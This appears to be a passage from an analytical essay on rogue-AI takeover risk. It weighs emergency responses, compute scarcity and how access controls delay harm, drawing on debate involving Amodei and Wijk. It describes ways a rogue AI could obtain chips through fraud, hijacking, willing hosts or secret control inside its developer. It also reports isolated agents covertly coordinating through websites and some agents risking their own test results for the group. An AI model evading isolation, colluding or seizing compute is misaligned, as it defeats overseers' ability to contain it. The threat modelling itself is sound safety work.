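| Nuclear explosions high above the ground | Damages electronics and power supplies | Buildings shield the equipment inside | Loss of electricity and communications; risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | Slows spreading and coordination | Many redundant connections, mostly outside US control | Disruption of finance, public safety and industry |
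| Releasing other AI programs to fight it | Takes over its machines or deletes its copies | Nobody has built such a program | People might lose control of these programs too |

A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometers of land would therefore take about

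15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, so the pulse might destroy many household electronics and leave large data centers working. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

An internet shutdown would be less destructive but hard to carry out. One method is to disable the servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organizations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the answers expired. But an AI could store the numerical addresses it needed and keep operating without the system.

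Physically cutting the connections would be more thorough. The internet has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, though some would take other routes. No shutdown would delete running copies of the AI. People would have to hunt for them without the internet, and cloud providers would lose their fastest way of warning one another.

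Vermeer considers counter-AI programs relatively more promising but highly speculative. One kind would copy itself widely to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and another would search for the rogue AI and delete it. The defenders' programs could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But restrictions that kept the programs under human control might also make them too weak to defeat it, and a program that copied itself onto other people's machines would be hard to remove afterwards.

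He concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning joint responses before a crisis. Prior agreements would make more limited measures possible, such as cutting the power to a single data center. For that to work, someone has to know which data center the AI is using and have the authority to cut its power.

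## Buying time or preventing takeover

Governments would need such drastic measures only if a rogue AI had become strong enough to threaten them. Some experts doubt that one could become that strong, because nearly all computing power belongs to someone else. John Thickstun of Cornell says in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that taking over the internet would require an enormous amount of computing power, that advanced chips are in limited supply, and that an AI would need human help to get many more of them.

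The scarcity argument has three premises:

1. An AI's power depends on its computing capacity.
2. Legitimate users hold nearly all of the world's capacity.
3. Access controls and other defenses keep the rogue share small.

If all three premises are true, a rogue AI cannot take over. The numbers support the second premise well, at least for AI that has left its developer's machines, but the other two are less certain.

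### How small the rogue share would be

The table compares Epoch AI's worldwide total of 15 million H100-equivalents with the outside sources of computing for which there is at least a rough estimate. Several of these estimates are the generous guesses made earlier.

| Source of computing | H100-equivalents | Compared with 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud fraud of Ho's size | Up to 430 | 0.003% |
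| Exposed AI servers and two million TV boxes | 170 | 0.001% |
| Fifty lax hosts | 3,200 | 0.02% |
| One gaming PC in a thousand | 5,000 | 0.03% |
| Every GPU on three cryptocurrency markets | 19,000 | 0.13% |
| All of these together | About 28,000 | 0.19% |

An AI would need about 27 times the combined total to reach 5%. Renting that much compute at $84 a day per H100 would cost $63 million a day, or $23 billion a year.

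The 2024 LessWrong exchange that included Hjalmar Wijk's bandwidth estimate was largely about whether anyone could keep rogue AI away from GPUs. One participant thought it would be hard to stop an AI from committing crimes for money but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing. The more copies it ran, the easier it would be to detect. It would also have to keep improving as fast as the leading AI companies, with far fewer chips, while people tried to shut it down.

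Wijk replied that the world had a great many untracked GPUs, both gaming cards and data-center chips, and that many sellers asked almost nothing about the buyer. An AI could also work through human helpers and front companies. Even if the United States and its allies bought up or confiscated gaming cards, other countries might keep looser rules. He thought denying a capable AI every GPU was unrealistic in a world like today's. Another reader said they had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without any identity check.

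But Wijk did not claim that rogue AI would get even 5% of all GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-resourced legitimate company. He expected the AI's position to worsen over time, as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully.

The two sides were mostly defending different claims. The three unchecked servers are good evidence that an AI could survive, but not that it could rent 10,000 of them. That many would cost about $6.7 million a day and still amount to only 0.5% of the world's AI chips. The evidence so far seems to support both Wijk's view that an AI will always be able to get some GPUs and his opponent's view that payment is a serious obstacle to getting a large share.

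A rogue AI doesn't have to train its own successor if it can download the next open-weight model, which weakens the point about keeping up with AI companies. It would improve at the pace of open-weight development without paying for it, but it would stay behind the best private models unless someone stole their weights.

### Harm that needs little computing

The first premise, that power depends on computing capacity, is doubtful because some kinds of harm require very little computing. In 2024, a faulty update from a single cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals around the world (Gulf News). An attacker who got control of such an update could do similar damage without owning many computers. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) that a swarm of AI agents would need to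 compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many chips they used, but GLM-5.2 offers a rough comparison. If one server with eight B200s handles 32 agents, 700 agents need 22 servers, or 176 chips. At the prices used earlier, these would cost about $31,000 a day. Ho obtained about $36,000 worth of computing a day from Amazon and Google. One successful fraud of that size could therefore supply enough computing for 700 agents, if a model of GLM-5.2's size is capable enough.

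Still, a rogue AI that shut down a region's hospitals for a week would not have taken over. People would respond, and they would control the police, the electricity supply and nearly all of the world's chips. To take over, the AI would have to keep winning against that response. Wijk accepted that this would probably require much greater capabilities, many more resources, or an AI already deployed in important places such as the military.

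The last of these is the main exception to the first premise. A human coup depends more on controlling the right institutions than on having a large share of the country's workers. An AI that ran a military command system might similarly need few chips of its own. Access controls on rented GPUs would not stop such an AI, because the people who deployed it would have given it both the position and the computers.

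### Machines whose owners say yes, or never know

Access controls keep out customers that an owner would refuse if it knew who they were, but they don't help when the owner is willing to host the AI. Some people might host an AI because they like it, share its aims or receive part of its income. If one in a thousand gaming PC owners volunteered their machines, the AI would gain the same 5,000 H100-equivalents as if it had hijacked them, and nobody would be trying to remove it.

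A willing company with 50,000 GPUs would supply more computing than every source in the table combined. Suppose it lets an AI run its business because the profits are good, and after a while nobody there understands the AI's decisions or dares to stop it. The company would still have an address, staff and a large electricity bill, so a government that understood the danger would know where to find it.

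Large data centers are another possible source, if an AI can break into them. In October, Anthropic warned that a rogue AI might do this to speed up its growth, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Anthropic's experiments did not include replication through commercial data centers, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Its researchers also said a model might scam people for compute credits, Cybernews reports. The provider would then see a payment from a real customer's balance.

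Taking over a whole data center would be hard to hide because customers would lose their machines and complain within minutes. Taking over a small part might go unnoticed for longer. One percent of a data center with 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, more than twice as many as Ho's stolen computing would rent.

The most serious problem for the scarcity argument is an AI that already runs inside its developer. Under the second premise, a developer's chips count as legitimate because the developer owns them, but takeover depends on who controls them. If one developer had a tenth of the world's AI chips and its own agents secretly controlled 5% of those, the agents would have 75,000 H100-equivalents, well over twice the total in the table. The agents would also be close to the most capable private models and the people who train them.

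The participant who thought payment was easy to stop also made this point. They expected companies to deploy millions of AI copies on purpose, some of them on sensitive work such as improving the next model, and worried more about an undetected misaligned copy there than about one running on stolen servers. This is a good reason not to treat cloud access controls as the main defense against takeover, but a weaker reason to neglect them, because an AI that its developer had caught might try to leave.

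### Amodei's warning and the skeptics

The dispute became much more public on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay containing his botnet warning. He worried that by some time between March and September 2027, a swarm could be capable of taking over "the entire internet" and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

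Amodei was extrapolating from the Hugging Face attack. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents risked their own test results on experiments that might help the group. Amodei called them a "fanatically devoted collective" and argued that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could do far more damage.

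Franzen reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had also coordinated through a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki, where they left roughly 18,000 posts, and that researchers later found at least ten other websites that OpenAI agents had used in this way. A swarm that can use any website that accepts posts is harder to shut down because it has no single command server for police to seize.

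Several security experts rejected the forecast. Vishal Misra of Columbia told CBS News that the internet has no central switch and that its varied equipment and operating systems help defend it. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considered a complete takeover nearly impossible and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a SentinelOne researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the Hugging Face attack showed negligence, not an extremely capable AI.

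The forecast's plausibility depends on the answer to Dhamani's question. Controlling every network and device looks infeasible, for the reason Misra gives. A botnet of a few million badly secured devices that keeps recovering from takedowns is much more plausible, since human criminals have already built botnets of that size. Amodei gave few details about which he meant. His phrase "entire internet" seems too strong, but a much smaller takeover could still be very expensive.

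Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, raised the objection closest to the scarcity argument. He told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its operator little once it has infected the devices, whereas an AI swarm needs models and computing power, a dependence he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company can cut off a swarm that uses its commercial model, and a swarm that uses an open-weight model instead has to pay for the chips.

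Having to pay for chips constrains a swarm that rents its machines, but a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built would leave that expense to its victims. The number of suitable machines an AI can break into would then be the limit. A large swarm of highly capable agents would still be constrained by the scarcity of good hardware.

### How much time controls buy

Even if controls can't prevent a dangerous rogue AI forever, they may postpone it. Suppose a rogue AI would have *C* chips without controls and has *C*/*k* with them. Suppose also that better models and software multiply the useful work each chip can do by *g* every year. After *t* years, the smaller number of chips does as much as *C* chips could do at the start if

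(*C* / *k*) × *g*ᵗ = *C*, so *g*ᵗ = *k* and *t* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*.

The number of chips cancels out, so the delay depends only on how much the controls reduce the AI's computing power and how fast efficiency improves.

| Annual improvement (*g*) | Computing cut 10-fold | Cut 100-fold | Cut 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
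| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

The 3-fold rate comes from research on training. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, an improvement of nearly 3-fold a year. The two higher rates allow for faster progress. A 6-fold rate would also result if efficiency tripled and the rogue AI doubled its number of chips each year.

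A rogue AI mostly needs inference, and progress in training may not carry over to it. A cheaper way to train the same model doesn't make the finished model any cheaper to run. Models that work through a problem at length before answering can also need more inference per task. However, developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model is much cheaper to run.

Epoch AI found a short lag between the best models and those that fit on one gaming card, which suggests that the rate for inference could be high. If a model that needed 512 GB of memory was matched within a year by one that fits in the card's 32 GB, the memory required for the same benchmark scores fell 16-fold. But the 512 GB is an assumption, and benchmarks may overstate what small models can do, so this doesn't establish that 16 is the right rate.

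To cut an AI's total compute 100-fold, the controls would also have to cover every important way it could get GPUs. In an invented example, an AI would otherwise rent 50,000 GPUs and hijack the equivalent of another 5,000. Cloud controls that cut its rentals 100-fold would leave it with 500 rented GPUs and the same 5,000 hijacked ones. Its total would fall only 10-fold, from 55,000 to 5,500, and at *g* = 3 the delay would be 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

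The formula fits dangers that require a fixed amount of useful work, such as finding a flaw in an old industrial controller that nobody will ever update. Each year's better models make that work easier. But a bank that updates its software can use better models too, so the danger to it depends on how much work the attacker can do compared with the defenders. If both sides improve at the same rate, a 100-fold cut in the attacker's computing remains a 100-fold disadvantage for as long as the controls work.

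Access controls could therefore help prevent a takeover that requires a rogue AI to outmatch everyone else, provided the defenders' own AI stays under control. But the controls only delay harm that takes a fixed amount of work.

### What people could do with the time

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), Amodei wrote in his essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if people used the time to make AI safer. He was arguing for slower development at the leading companies, which would delay the danger from every AI system. Access controls delay only the danger from rogue AI outside those companies, so the same delay would be worth less.

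To delay a rogue AI by two years, controls would have to cut its computing power 9-fold if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, 36-fold if it improves 6-fold, and 256-fold if it improves 16-fold. A 9-fold cut looks achievable for rented machines, but a 256-fold cut looks very difficult because of how much computing power an AI might get without renting any.

Security updates are probably the most straightforward use of the time. A company like Google can strengthen its defenses quickly, but smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water systems can take years, as Gulf News notes. A delay of 1.7 years might end before many had finished updating. Anthropic's recommendations for household devices include safer default settings and monitoring for large transfers of model files, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026). The safer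 defaults would help only as people replaced old devices.

Defenders could also use AI to find flaws before a rogue AI does. If legitimate users devoted 1% of the world's AI chips to this, they would have 150,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times the total in the table of rogue sources. A delay therefore helps defenders more if they use their computing for defense in the meantime. They could still fail, because they have to install each fix and an attacker may need only one machine without it.

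Researchers could use the time to learn how to tell what a model is trying to do. Amodei wrote that "we still only understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, 2026). Better methods might let a developer detect an agent before it copies itself out, which would protect the machines that cloud controls don't cover.

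Governments could try to agree to limit AI development or to jointly shut down rogue systems. Amodei wants the United States to consider antitrust waivers so that its AI companies can coordinate, and he wants democracies to seek cooperation with authoritarian governments. But he thinks an agreement on a global pause is unlikely, according to TechRadar.

The LessWrong participants disagreed about whether rogue AI would make such an agreement harder. One argued that governments able to coordinate on a major slowdown could also severely restrict rogue AI. Another replied that cutting it off completely might be considerably harder than slowing development, and guessed that powerful AIs in the wild could make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work, lowering a 50% chance to 40%, for example. Even as a guess, this is a reason to keep the rogue population small if nobody can eliminate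 it.

### When the delay is worth little

Controls do not delay a particular harm if they leave the AI enough computing power to cause it. If 176 chips are enough to run a swarm the size of the one that attacked Hugging Face, an AI cut from 50,000 chips to 500 could still run one.

A leak of model weights can also shorten the delay suddenly. If controls have cut a rogue AI's computing 100-fold, and it then obtains a private model that does ten times as much useful work per chip as the best open-weight model, half of the delay disappears, whatever the rate of improvement. In this example, protecting the weights of the best models therefore preserves as much delay as another 10-fold cut in rogue computing would add.

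Delay also helps less if the AI uses the time better than people do. It could store dormant copies, learn which providers overlook it and recruit helpers, while hospitals put off updates because nothing bad has happened yet. A small, visible outbreak might make people take the problem more seriously. That would not justify allowing one, but a quiet delay is useful only if somebody has a plan for it and the money to carry it out.

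### How controls could backfire

Strict cloud checks could push a rogue AI from renting machines to stealing them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen a number of human attackers make a similar shift, moving to open-weight models after running into Claude's safeguards, according to Sabin. The replacement models may be worse, so the safeguards may still have hindered the attackers, but Anthropic can't monitor those models.

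Switching from renting machines to stealing them could make things worse if stolen machines last longer. Suppose copies that rent machines set up 4% more copies a day and providers remove 5% a day, while copies that steal machines set up 2% more and lose 1% a day. From 100 copies, the renting population falls to about 55 in 60 days, and the stealing one grows to about 180. Pushing this AI out of the cloud would turn a shrinking population into a growing one, even though it would halve the rate at which copies obtain machines.

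This can happen only if the AI would otherwise have chosen the easier route, because an AI that understood these rates would steal machines from the start. Even so, the example supports pairing stricter signup checks with better security for the machines an AI might steal instead. It also supports letting a new customer rent one small machine under close watch rather than refusing every doubtful customer.

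Burdensome checks could also drive honest customers to providers that don't run them. Those providers would earn more and could buy more GPUs, and a rogue AI would find it easier to hide among their new customers. Light checks for small orders would reduce this effect while making it only slightly easier for an AI to rent thousands of machines.

False assurance may be a greater danger than displacement. A company might cite cloud providers' identity checks as a reason to spend less on guarding its own weights, or a government might pass a cloud law and consider the problem solved. Neither would be safe from an AI that used a stolen account or never left its developer's machines.

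Safety tests can create the same impression. Wijk argued that if tests clearly showed an AI couldn't do the security work needed to avoid shutdown, this would be fairly strong evidence that it posed no threat as an independent rogue agent. Another participant pointed out that the same AI might still cause serious problems using the access its developer had given it, and Wijk agreed that his original claim was too broad. When deciding how much to spend on protecting its weights, a developer should assume that a stolen copy will end up running on a computer somewhere.
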